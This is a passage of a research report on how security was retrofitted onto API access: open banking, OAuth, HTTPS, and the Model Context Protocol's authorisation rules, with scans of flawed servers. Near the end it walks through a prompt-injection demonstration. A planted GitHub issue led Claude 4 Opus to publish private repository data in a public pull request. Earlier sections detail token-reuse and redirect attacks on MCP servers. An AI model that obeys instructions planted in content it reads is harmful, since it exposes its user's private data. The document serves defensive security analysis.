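The rule required banks with at least $850 million in assets to share data electronically, starting with the largest in April 2026 and ending with the smallest in April 2030. Banks could not charge for this access. An app could collect only what it reasonably needed for the service the customer had requested, and for no more than a year. The rule did not ban scraping outright.

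A bank and two banking associations sued the day the CFPB finished the rule, arguing that the agency had exceeded its powers. Under new leadership, the CFPB told the court in May 2025 that its own rule was unlawful. In July it instead promised to rewrite the rule quickly. Its notice of August 2025, *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration*, reopened several basic questions, including who may request data on a customer's behalf and whether banks may charge.

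The court had already moved the first deadline to 30 June 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025). In October 2025, the court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The CFPB had hoped to finish a replacement by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 it decided to hold a full public consultation, according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026).

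By early August 2026 the CFPB had sent a new proposal, still secret, to the White House for a review that normally takes up to 90 days. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) cited an earlier report that banks might have to answer a certain number of requests for free and could charge for the rest. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 14 August 2026) reported that experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on the fees. Even after a prompt review, the CFPB would still have to take public comments and issue a final text, so a replacement was unlikely to be in force by the end of 2026.

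The 2024 rule formally remains law in the meantime. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) notes that the court's order binds only the CFPB, and that state officials might try to enforce the rule themselves. Bills in New York would create a similar duty under state law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. A bill in Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act, would instead protect scraping. Aggregators would have to disclose the risks of scraping and let customers opt out, but banks could not block it for customers who had not opted out.

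### What the mandates achieved

| | European Union | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | PSD2, November 2015 | CMA order, February 2017 | CFPB rule, October 2024 |
| First deadline for banks' live interfaces | September 2019 | January 2018 | April 2026, later postponed and never enforced |
| Shut-off of scraping under the customer's identity | September 2019, for payment accounts | March 2020, for payment accounts | None |

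The EU's shut-off came almost 46 months after it adopted PSD2, while Twitter's came almost 33 months after OAuth's final text. Legal force therefore did not make the change faster, but it did make the change apply to every bank and licensed company, which American contracts have not done.

The mandates did not clearly make data sharing more popular. In the UK, the number of users passed one million in January 2020 and ten million in July 2024, or about one resident in seven. According to the Congressional Research Service, at least 100 million people in the United States had authorised outside access to their financial data by 2024, or nearly one in three. The American figure includes scraping and may include people who no longer use the service, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks. Still, large numbers of Americans evidently shared their data without an enforceable right to an API.

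Scraping also continues in Europe for accounts that PSD2 does not cover. The directive applies to payment accounts, so an app that shows a customer's pension or mortgage may still have to ask for a password. For payment accounts, complaints shifted to the quality of the APIs. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority had to tell national regulators which practices counted as illegal obstacles, such as making customers authenticate more often than necessary or type in their account numbers by hand. Banks had to provide access without charging for it, and often had little reason to do more than the minimum.

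One security rule required customers to authenticate with their bank again every 90 days to keep a budgeting app connected, and apps lost users who ignored the request or gave up. In 2022, the UK let customers confirm their consent in the app instead. In July 2023, nearly four years after the rule took effect, the EU extended the interval to 180 days but kept the bank login.

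## What drove the changes: incidents, standards bodies and incentives

The table gives the five milestones for each of the four cases, with the time each one took.

| Milestone | OAuth 1.0 and Twitter | OAuth 2.0 | Facebook and Gmail apps | UK bank accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First common specification | December 2007, 13 months after the first talks | October 2012, 29 months after the first draft | None, because each company wrote its own rules | By January 2018, within 11 months of the order |
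| First flaw found in the specification itself | April 2009, 16 months after the final text | By September 2015, within 35 months | Not applicable | Shared with OAuth 2.0 |
| Formal standard | None (the April 2010 RFC was Informational) | October 2012 | None | March 2021, 38 months after the banks' deadline |
| Shut-off of the insecure method | August 2010, about 33 months after the final text | No common date | Facebook: April 2015, 12 months after the announcement. Gmail: March 2019, under 6 months after it | March 2020, 26 months after the banks' deadline |
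| Consolidated security advice | No separate document | January 2013, then January 2025, over 12 years after the standard | None | Shared with OAuth 2.0 |

Twitter's API stopped accepting passwords more than two years before OAuth became a formal standard. In the UK, scraping under the customer's identity ended a year before the final version of FAPI 1.0, the banks' security profile. Facebook and Google never had a common standard for the permissions they withdrew. The arrival of a formal standard therefore did not cause these shut-offs.

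### Which incidents changed the rules

Some incidents led to new rules quickly. Google tightened app registration eight days after the Google Docs worm. Within three weeks of publicly acknowledging the Cambridge Analytica transfer, Facebook cut back what apps could request. OAuth 1.0 providers had a corrected specification two months after the session fixation advisory.

Other incidents changed little. After the Twply sale and the account takeovers of January 2009, Twitter went ahead with an OAuth trial it was already planning and kept accepting passwords for nearly 20 more months. Facebook knew about the Cambridge Analytica transfer for 27 months before acknowledging it. After the Drift theft, Salesforce's emergency measures applied only to Drift, and ten months later an intruder stole Klue's tokens in much the same way.

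Blame and control over the rules explain the difference better than the amount of harm, since the Google Docs worm did far less damage than the Drift theft. The public blamed Google for the worm and Facebook for Cambridge Analytica, and each company could change its own rules without asking anyone. In the Drift case, investigators found no flaw in Salesforce, so most of the blame fell on Drift's owner.

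Facebook announced the end of friend permissions in April 2014, two months before Aleksandr Kogan agreed to collect data for Cambridge Analytica. The best-known misuse of those permissions therefore cannot have caused Facebook to close them. The British regulator introduced its bank rules because large banks faced too little competition. Neither the British nor the European bank rules followed a particular break-in.

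Publishing an attack also did not stop people from using it. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (RFC 9700; Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers were still exploiting known weaknesses in OAuth software, although the IETF had described most of these threats in 2013. It concludes that developers needed more specific advice and defences that were easier to build.

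### Did standards bodies lead or follow?

The IETF mostly followed companies in the basic design of OAuth. OAuth 1.0 drew on companies' existing schemes, and OAuth 2.0 drew on WRAP, another design by large providers. Facebook was using a draft of OAuth 2.0 long before the final version was published. British banks likewise adopted FAPI while it was still a draft.

The same is partly true of RFC 9700. Its drafting record, *OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Labunets, Fett and colleagues, 2024), includes Hannes Tschofenig's November 2023 summary for the IETF's reviewers, which reported that many implementations already existed and that the open banking sector in particular followed the guidance. The RFC came out nearly 15 months later.

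The working group, however, was ahead of the large providers in defending against subtle attacks. More than three years after it standardised the server-name check against mix-up attacks, researchers found major vendors vulnerable to a newer form of the attack. Large companies had little reason to invent such a defence alone, since it works only if the client and the authorisation server follow the same rule.

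The IETF cannot set a shut-off date. Lodderstedt and colleagues accept that following their advice, including the ban on the password grant, may break existing connections. They give developers no deadline and recommend upgrading "as soon as feasible". A provider that still accepts the password grant breaks the rule but faces no penalty from the IETF.

The advice also does not stay complete for long. The working group published its first draft of an update to RFC 9700, by Würtele and colleagues, ten months after the RFC itself.

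### Who lost, who paid and who gained control

In their 2006 review, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design. Systems are most likely to fail when the people guarding them don't suffer from the failure. In their example, US banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks usually got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud, apparently because staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously and became careless.

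The same questions help with the changes to API access.

| Change | Who bore the losses before it | Who paid for it | Who gained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter stops accepting passwords | Users | Developers | Twitter |
| Facebook closes friend permissions | Users' friends | Developers | Facebook |
| Google restricts Gmail apps | Users | Developers | Google |
| EU and UK banks provide secure access | Customers and banks | Banks | Regulators and licensed companies |
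| US banks sign contracts with aggregators | Customers and banks | Both sides, with fees for some aggregators | Banks |

Twitter, Facebook and Google each chose a change that gave them more power over developers and mainly cost other companies money. European and British banks had to pay for APIs that would help their competitors, and it took a legal order to make them all provide them.

Banks in the United States responded to the same technical change in two ways. Several large banks moved aggregators to APIs under contracts they could negotiate, and JPMorganChase could charge for access. But when the CFPB issued a rule that required access and banned fees, the industry immediately sued. Both arrangements would have replaced shared passwords, so security cannot explain the difference. Fees and control probably do, although the banks' legal argument was that the CFPB had exceeded its powers.

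Anderson and Moore also describe a common pattern among platforms. A platform's owner needs other companies to make products for the platform, and security makes that harder for them, so the owner tends to ignore security at first. Once the platform dominates its market, the owner adds more security than the platform needs to lock customers in.

Twitter fits the first half well. It began with passwords because they were convenient for developers, and dropped them only once its API was popular. Facebook also fits, since it opened friends' data to developers in 2010 and ended that access once the company was much larger. The second half fits less well, because dropping passwords was hardly excessive. Some platforms also didn't begin this way, as Flickr's and Google's early token schemes show.

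Customers also cannot easily see how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore borrow the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000. Buyers cannot tell them apart and will not pay $2,000, so owners of good cars stop selling and the price falls towards $1,000. Similarly, companies that connected Drift or Klue to their sales records could not see how carefully either company guarded its tokens, so a more careful supplier would have struggled to charge extra for that care. The published FAPI test results give banks' customers and partners some of this missing information.

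Incentives therefore explain more of these cases than incidents or standards bodies do, especially who acted and who resisted. They explain the timing less well. Twitter stood to gain control over developers as early as 2007, but it could not turn off password access until it had a working alternative that enough developers could use. An incident can bring the change forward because bad publicity makes the platform suffer for its users' losses.

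### Encryption of web traffic as an outside check

These four cases involve many of the same companies and people, so a pattern among them might not hold elsewhere. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, HTTP, is a case outside API access that we can use to check the pattern. Without HTTPS, anyone on the route between a browser and a website can read or change the data they exchange.

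The IETF published HTTPS as an RFC in 2000. Felt, Barnes and colleagues found in *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* that half of the top websites still used HTTP by default in February 2017, and that most smaller sites did not support HTTPS at all. But the number of top sites using HTTPS by default had doubled in a year. More than half of desktop browsing was encrypted by then, partly because people spend much of their time on a few large sites.

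For most of those 17 years, website owners had little reason to switch. They had to buy a certificate, a file that proves a site's identity to browsers, and installing it was difficult. Their visitors bore most of the risk of not having one. Encryption spread early among sites that took payments because payment card companies required it.

Felt and colleagues trace the wider push to public reports of surveillance and tampering. Several measures then changed the costs:

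- **Free certificates.** Let's Encrypt, a certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates), made them free and automatic. It had more than 20 million active certificates by January 2017.
- **Browser warnings.** In early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people who were about to type passwords or card numbers into HTTP pages. A site that did nothing now risked losing customers.
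- **Search ranking.** Google gave HTTPS sites a very slight advantage in its results.
- **A government mandate.** The White House budget office required HTTPS on US federal websites, with a deadline at the end of 2016.

*HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Chrome page visits using HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The federal mandate, free certificates and browser warnings overlapped, so we cannot tell from these figures how much each contributed. The mandate cannot have directly produced most of the rise, because it covered only a small part of the web. Free certificates and browser warnings reached far more sites.

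Default settings also mattered. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric, 2021) found that most popular websites had secure settings, largely because big cloud providers supplied them. Most individually configured servers were insecure, and the standard software and online guides their operators relied on were often insecure too.

Growth then stalled for about five years. When Chrome's engineers contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP visits, they found that many could switch fairly easily but had never given it any attention. Chrome had labelled HTTP pages "Not Secure", but *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) lists three weaknesses of such labels. People may not notice them, a browser has no time to show one when a page redirects immediately, and the label appears only after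 the connection has exposed the user's data.

In October 2026 Chrome began asking all users for permission before opening a public site over HTTP. Google could do this only because so few sites still needed HTTP. In an earlier trial, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week. Users can click through the warning, so HTTP still works 26 years after the IETF published HTTPS.

The history of HTTPS supports the conclusion about incentives. The specification had been ready for years when a public scandal started the push to use it, but adoption rose quickly only when switching became cheap and staying on HTTP put sites at a disadvantage.

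### Why retrofitted security is slow

Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, treat HTTPS as one example of a wider pattern. The internet's early designers worked in a small academic community whose members trusted one another, and they did not prioritise security. Adding security later has been slow even where the technology worked, and Bucknall and colleagues divide the obstacles into two kinds.

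Practical obstacles include the cost of building the new method, slower performance and the risk of interrupting a service. New software also has to keep working with old software, which is why MCP has already kept an older way of registering clients. An attacker may be able to exploit the old method for as long as it remains available.

If a protection works only when most others have it too, no organisation gains much by adopting it first, so each has a reason to wait. People also judge the price of security against the insecure version they already have. They may refuse to pay extra for a secure method that they would have accepted if it had been the only option.

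Their other examples have spread even more slowly than HTTPS. The IETF standardised IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, in 1998, and it serves about half of users. DNSSEC, which lets a computer check that a domain name leads to the right address, dates from 2005, and its adoption is still below 10%. RPKI, which protects the way networks direct traffic to one another, only recently reached 50% coverage.

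All these examples are slow, so they cannot show how often retrofitting is slow. Bucknall and colleagues mention a faster replacement in their history of the internet. ARPANET, the US military research network that preceded the internet, permanently disabled its original protocol on 1 January 1983, about 16 months after the specifications for its successor, TCP/IP, came out. That change was not mainly about security, and the network was tiny by later standards, but it shows that replacing a protocol need not take decades.

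A current example affects far more computers. On 3 December 2026 Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gave less than 15 weeks' notice that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that sign with a common type of key called P-256, starting on 15 March 2027. Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency had warned the day before that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption in use, although a British official saw "no immediate threat". Mozilla, which makes Firefox, is doing the same as Google, according to AsiaOne's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026).

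Hurst (2026), in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*, calculated that about 23% of the web's current certificates depend on such keys. But only eight organisations have to change their systems, and nearly all the affected certificates will expire before the deadline. Most website owners will get a suitable replacement at their next renewal without noticing. Google set the deadline, and its own certificate authority has the most work to do because it issued about two-thirds of the affected certificates.

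The fast replacements happened where a single organisation could refuse the old method and make everyone else follow. Twitter could do that for its API, ARPANET's managers could do it for their network, and Chrome has enough users to do it to certificate authorities. Nobody can do it for IPv6 or DNSSEC, which have spread slowly. Anderson and Moore point out that a protection can also spread if it benefits each organisation from the first day. SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers securely, spread one company at a time for this reason. OAuth has some of the same advantage, because a provider that stops taking passwords protects its own users whatever other providers do.

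### Time to write a rule and time to replace old software

The long intervals in these histories reflect both the time people need to agree on a rule and the time they need to replace what is already in use.

| Case | Writing the rule | Replacing the old method | Which took longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter passwords | 13 months | About 33 months | Replacement |
| OAuth 2.0 security advice | Over 12 years from the standard to RFC 9700 | Unfinished, with no common deadline | Writing, so far |
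| Gmail restrictions | About 3 months after the press report | Under 6 months | Replacement |
| UK bank access | 11 months | 26 months | Replacement |
| US bank access | 14 years from the law to the CFPB's rule | Never began under the rule | Writing |
| HTTPS | 4 years after HTTP/1.0 | Over 20 years | Replacement |

Facebook's closure of friend permissions is missing because the company did not say when it began planning the change. The EU case is hard to classify because the writing of the rules and the replacement overlapped during the 46 months before the shut-off. Banks and fintechs were still arguing over the technical rules in May 2017, 18 months after the directive.

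Replacement was the longer stage in most cases, but much of that time was spent waiting. Twitter announced its shut-off two years after OAuth 1.0 was final, and the switch then took less than nine months. Many of the HTTP sites that Chrome's engineers contacted had also put off a fairly easy change. A firm deadline shortened the wait in both cases, although Twitter had to postpone its first one by two months.

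RFC 9700 took so long mainly because its subject kept changing. Formal review and editing account for only about a tenth of the 12 years. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that OAuth's designers expected each client to know its servers in advance, but clients later began connecting to new ones while running. Banks and health services also adopted OAuth and needed stronger protection, and browsers changed in ways that affected the implicit grant. Tschofenig adds that some problems needed new standards before the group could recommend a solution.

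In the United States, the delay in writing a rule for banks had more to do with politics and the courts. The CFPB took six years to start work on the rule and later turned against it. Even without a rule, some aggregators were already moving to APIs under private contracts, but each bank decided when, and on what terms, its customers could stop sharing their passwords.

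## The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP, from November 2024, had no authorisation framework. By July 2026 MCP had a detailed one, built almost entirely from OAuth specifications. Its maintainers wrote the rules in four rounds, roughly three to eight months apart. Dhamsania (*MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, 2026) warns that older servers may not follow the newer rules, and scans of live servers support this.

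### OAuth arrives in March 2025

Zhou and colleagues attribute the lack of authorisation rules in MCP's first version to the protocol's origins as a way to connect programs on a user's own machine. Developers who put a server on the internet had to devise their own protection or leave it unprotected.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists an authorisation framework based on OAuth 2.1 among the major changes of 26 March 2025. The framework covered only remote servers and required clients to use PKCE to protect their authorisation codes.

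In this version's example, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) server was also the authorisation server. If it did not publish the addresses of its login pages, the client had to try standard ones, such as "/authorize" and "/token" on the server's domain. The rules allowed a separate authorisation server, but a developer who followed the example to offer a weather tool also had to run logins and issue tokens.

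Servers that relied on an outside service also had to send the user to that service, collect its token, issue their own token and keep the two matched, even when the first expired.

### Tokens for one server only

Under the version of 18 June 2025, MCP servers no longer had to issue tokens or handle logins (Parecki, 2025). They became ordinary resource servers, which only check tokens, and could leave the rest to an authorisation server that a company already ran.

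To help clients find that authorisation server, each MCP server now had to publish a short file, called protected resource metadata, naming the authorisation servers whose tokens it accepts. But a malicious server can list any authorisation server in this file, including one that belongs to somebody else.

Dissanayaka (2026) warns in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* that a malicious server could take a token it receives and use it at another server that trusts the same login service. For example, if an employee connects their assistant to both the company's file store and an attacker's recipe server through MCP, the attacker could try to use the token sent to the recipe server to reach the company's documents.

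1. **False directions.** The recipe server refuses the assistant's first request and names the company's login service as its authorisation server.
2. **Approval.** The employee sees the company's genuine login page, which names their usual assistant, and agrees.
3. **Handover.** The assistant sends the new token to the recipe server with its next request.
4. **Reuse.** The recipe server presents the token to the file store. The file store confirms that the company's login service issued it and that it has not expired, then returns the documents.

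The June 2025 rules address this with resource indicators. When a client requests a token, it must give the address of the MCP server it will use, and the authorisation server ties the token to that address. In the example, the token would name the recipe server, so the file store would have to reject it. The rules also forbid a server from forwarding a client's token to another service. If the file store needs data from a storage company, it has to obtain a separate token.

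The stated reason for adding resource indicators to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) was to prevent malicious servers from obtaining access tokens. A flaw in the specification was therefore public within eight months of MCP's release, whereas the first flaw in OAuth 1.0 came to light after 16 months.

The repair depends on the authorisation server, which is other people's software. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) states that a resource indicator restricts a token only if that server supports the feature. Otherwise, the MCP server must confirm in another way that the token was intended for it.

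### Why clients are hard to register

The makers of a printing service can register it by hand with a few photo sites because they know in advance which ones it will use. But an MCP client may first encounter a server when a user types in its address. Registering 20 assistants by hand with each of the 2,428 OAuth-enabled servers that Zhou and colleagues found would take 48,560 registrations.

The first two sets of rules recommended automatic registration, which the IETF calls dynamic client registration. The client sends its name and return addresses to the authorisation server and receives an identifier. The March 2025 version of the protocol called automatic registration "crucial", because clients could not know every server in advance and manual registration would inconvenience users.

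The drawback is that anyone can send such a request. Zhou and colleagues found the problem in a server that lets coding assistants read an application's error reports. An attacker could register a client with a return address on the attacker's website, then send a victim a link to the real approval page. If the victim agreed, the authorisation server would send the code to the attacker. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the grant and already has the secret.

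The version of 25 November 2025 recommended client metadata documents instead of automatic registration, which became optional. The client's identifier is the web address of a document, such as `app.example.com/client.json`, where the developer publishes the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server fetches this document and checks that it lists the return address in the request. An attacker can copy the identifier, but cannot add a return address without control of the developer's website.

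| | Registration by hand | Automatic registration | Client metadata document |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the server learns about the client | A developer or user supplies the details | The client sends its details and receives an identifier | The server reads a document that the client's developer publishes |
| Work for each new authorisation server | A new registration | A new registration, without human effort | None, because the same identifier works everywhere |
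| What the server stores | One record for each client | A record for every client that registers, however briefly it exists | At most a temporary copy of the document |
| Protection against a false return address | Somebody can check it | Only the server's own policy | The document must list it |
| Position in July 2026 | First choice if the client already has an identifier | Deprecated, as a fallback | Recommended for clients and servers with no previous connection |

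Attackers can publish a metadata document under a familiar name, so an authorisation server may still need a policy on which domains to trust. The server also has to fetch the document from an address that a stranger chose, and an attacker could use this to make it contact private systems on its own network.

Desktop assistants are particularly hard to identify. They often receive the authorisation code at "localhost", an address that refers to the user's own machine. Another program on that machine can impersonate the assistant by presenting its public identifier and waiting at that address for the code. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, the assistant's metadata document alone cannot prevent this. The authorisation server must show the user the host name in the return address and should add a warning, but users may not understand either.

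The Model Context Protocol rules of November 2025 also required clients to stop if an authorisation server did not list support for PKCE. A server could specify which scope a particular action needed, so the client did not have to request every permission at the start.

### One connection under the July 2026 rules

The version of 28 July 2026 deprecated automatic registration and required clients to check which authorisation server had answered them. The check defends against mix-up attacks, in which a client sends one server's authorisation code to another. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* quotes the reasoning behind the new rule, which was that such attacks are more common in MCP because one client deals with many servers.

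In Dissanayaka's example, a user asks a desktop assistant for a board presentation from the company file store, which the assistant has never contacted. If both sides use metadata documents, the connection works as follows.

1. **Refusal.** The assistant requests the presentation without a token. The file store refuses and replies with the address of its metadata and the scope it requires, such as "files:read".
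2. **Discovery.** The assistant reads the metadata to find the authorisation server, then reads that server's own metadata. It records the server's official name and confirms that the server supports PKCE.
3. **Request.** The assistant opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains the assistant's identifier, its return address, the scope, the scrambled PKCE secret and the address of the file store.
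4. **Consent.** The authorisation server fetches the assistant's metadata document and checks the return address against it. The user logs in and approves the request.
5. **Reply.** The authorisation server sends back a code together with its own name. The assistant compares this name with the one it recorded and stops if they differ.
6. **Token.** The assistant exchanges the code, giving the original PKCE secret and the file store's address again. It receives a token that works only at the file store.
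7. **Accepted call.** The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached. The file store checks that the token is valid, names the file store and covers reading, then returns the presentation.

If the assistant later tries to delete a file, the file store rejects the request and returns an error that identifies the missing scope. The assistant can then ask the user for wider access. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth can establish that this new grant is valid, but not that the agent should have requested it.

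The client can skip the name check in the fifth step if the authorisation server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will. Under the Model Context Protocol rules, authorisation servers "should" send their name but do not have to. A later version is expected to make the name compulsory.

Under a related rule in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients that store registration details must keep a separate set for each authorisation server and register again if an MCP server changes its authorisation server.

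### Central approval for companies

Every employee normally has to go through the consent process separately for each server. In June 2026 the MCP project declared that enterprise-managed authorisation, an alternative for organisations, was stable. It called repeated consent requests one of the biggest problems for companies that use MCP. Security teams also had no central record of what employees had approved, and could not stop them from connecting a personal account to a work tool.

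With the new extension, an administrator decides which groups of employees may use which MCP servers. The administrator sets this in the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to their work applications. When an employee logs in to an assistant, the identity provider gives the assistant a signed statement about the employee. The assistant exchanges this statement for an access token from the MCP server's authorisation server, and the employee sees no separate consent page.

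Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, and Visual Studio Code also adopted it. Seven services supported it at launch, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma.

Central approval makes access easier to audit and cancel, and employees who face fewer consent pages may pay more attention to those that remain. But an assistant now connects to all of an employee's approved servers at the first login, including ones the employee may not need for months. If a hostile document then misleads the assistant, the assistant has more tools to misuse. The extension also does nothing for people who use MCP outside an organisation.

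### Flaws in live servers

Zhou and colleagues published the most detailed test of whether servers follow these rules in May 2026, before the July version came out. They searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 possible MCP servers. They sent each one an opening MCP message and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these at random, and all but one were real MCP servers.

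| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Most of the servers without authentication that the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, and anyone who could connect to it could read more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

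The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers. They connected to each server through Visual Studio Code, recorded the traffic and altered requests to see which it would wrongly accept. They confirmed each result by hand and stopped before reaching real users' data. Every server had at least one flaw, and the researchers reported 325 in total.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
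| Automatic registration accepts any return address | 114 |
| The server accepts requests without PKCE or with its weak "plain" method | 81 |
| The consent page does not show the return address | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| The server requires PKCE from the agent but does not use it with an outside service | 12 |
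| An attacker can alter a return address that the server passes through an outside login | 7 |
| An authorisation code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that links a request to its reply is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the reported total. The difference is too small to affect the main findings.

Some flaws are more serious in combination. One server, which let agents edit documents in a user's workspace, accepted false return addresses and did not require PKCE. An attacker could send the victim a link that directed the authorisation code to the attacker's website and left out the PKCE challenge. The server would then exchange the stolen code for a token without requiring a secret. Requiring clients to use PKCE does not prevent this attack, because the attacker writes the request and can leave PKCE out.

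The specification contributed to the most common flaw. Its early rules recommended automatic registration and let each server set its own policy, so a developer could follow them and still accept a redirect address from an unknown client. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers chose automatic registration because it was convenient and came with existing OAuth software.

### How far the 119 servers represent the rest

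Every tested server had a flaw, but the tests covered only a narrow group. They required automatic registration, so the researchers started with the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised it, or 46% of the total. The 96.6% rate of registration flaws among tested servers therefore cannot be generalised to all OAuth servers.

They removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication after all and 7 that behaved abnormally. They could not test another 573, including 316 that restricted access to a particular organisation. Those 316 may well have been more secure than the servers that remained. The final 119 were about 5% of the OAuth servers in the scan.

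The scan probably missed servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which pass on traffic for many websites. The researchers looked for only nine types of flaw, so the 119 servers may have had others.

### Comparing the counts

Other counts cover different sets of servers. Bloomberry (2026) searched two million companies for web addresses beginning with "mcp." and had found 1,412 servers by February 2026. *Exposed by Design* (2026), from August, tested 414 servers on the open internet. *MCP Server Security Best Practices (2026)* (Aleinikov, 2026) used data from a directory of MCP servers in December.

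| Source | Servers counted | No authentication | No OAuth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberry | Company servers whose method it could determine | 38.7% | Not given |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live servers from two search engines | 40.55% | 69.55% |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers on the open internet | Not given | 91.8% |
| Aleinikov | 8,774 remote servers from a directory | 53% | Not given |

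The 91.8% figure includes servers protected by a fixed token or key, so it is not comparable with the 40.55% from Zhou and colleagues. Their 69.55% is a closer comparison, though the two groups of researchers found their servers in different ways.

The rise from 38.7% to 53% also does not show that security got worse during 2026, because companies that set up a dedicated web address may take more care than the average developer in a public directory. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) warns against comparing published shares directly for similar reasons. The population also changes quickly. Of 991 registry entries whose history that study could trace, 581 first appeared after an earlier study had begun collecting data.

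Even the count of servers depends on the scan. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) reported 12,520 services on 28 April, four days after its scans began, and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Part of that increase came from better detection.

The counts all show that servers without authentication were common throughout the year. Hosting companies may be able to change this faster than individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, a host that requires an access token for every server, while 35% of the servers hosted elsewhere were open. The group hosted elsewhere seems to have been small, since the study examined only seven open servers in it. Still, the result fits the history of HTTPS, where large cloud providers gave most popular websites secure settings.

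### What remains optional

Authorisation is still optional in MCP. This is reasonable for a server that offers public documentation, but it also lets a company put private records online without any login. The July 2026 rules still rely on bearer tokens, so anyone who steals a token can use it at the server it names until it expires. Authorisation servers "should" keep that period short, but this is a recommendation, not a requirement.

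Automatic registration remains available for authorisation servers that do not support metadata documents, but clients should try it only after the other methods. Under a policy the project adopted with the July version, a deprecated feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, which for automatic registration means until at least late July 2027. Past versions came out at irregular intervals, but *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* sets out a schedule that begins in March 2027. Under that schedule, the first version after July 2027 is due in September.

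Automatic registration could last much longer. In March 2025 the project replaced its method of sending messages to remote servers, but the old one was still in the specification 16 months later. Most developers switched anyway, and Bloomberry found that only 7% of servers still used the old method in February 2026. It thought developers would also adopt authentication if the main software kits made it the default.

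Removing automatic registration from a new version of MCP would not remove it from existing servers. A server can support old and new versions together, and the project has set no date for retiring the old ones. Wiz's *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers* reports that nearly all the exposed servers it examined still accepted the November 2024 version, which predates the authorisation rules.

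Even if honest clients stop using automatic registration, an attacker can still register false return addresses with any authorisation server that accepts them. The weakness therefore lasts until each operator restricts registration or turns it off.

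## Security failures in agent tool deployments

An MCP server can follow every authorisation rule and still be part of a security failure. OAuth does not control what an agent reads, and it does not guarantee that a tool's developer is honest or that the server's code works properly. Those gaps account for five of the best-documented failures involving agent tools.

| Case | Demonstration or attack | Repair | Would OAuth rules have stopped it? |
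|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue, May 2025 | Demonstration | No complete fix | Only if the token excluded private repositories |
| Asana, June 2025 | Neither: an accidental flaw with no known misuse | Asana shut the server down on finding the flaw, five weeks after launch | No |
| mcp-remote, July 2025 | Demonstration | The maintainer had fixed it by the time of disclosure | No |
| Postmark copy, September 2025 | Attack | The developer deleted the package, but installed copies kept working | No |
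| ClawHavoc, early 2026 | Attack | Speed not reported | No |

### The GitHub issue that misled an agent

GitHub keeps code in public or private repositories, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how two researchers used an issue to reach private repositories. They set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a simple game and several private ones, and connected the account to Claude Desktop through GitHub's official MCP server. Then they posted an issue about the game that contained instructions for an AI model.

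When the user asked the agent to look at the game's open issues, the agent read the planted text and followed the instructions in it. It collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the game's code that anyone could read. The pull request revealed the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

The agent never exceeded its permissions. Invariant Labs found no flaw in GitHub's server code and concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem alone. The model, Claude 4 Opus, was new at the time and had extensive safety training. A single demonstration cannot show how often such an attack would succeed or how well later models would resist it.

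### Why a narrow token does not stop prompt injection

When an API checks an agent's token, it does not check the issue, email or web page that prompted the request. If a user has authorised an agent to open pull requests, the API will accept a request to open one even if a stranger misled the agent into making it.
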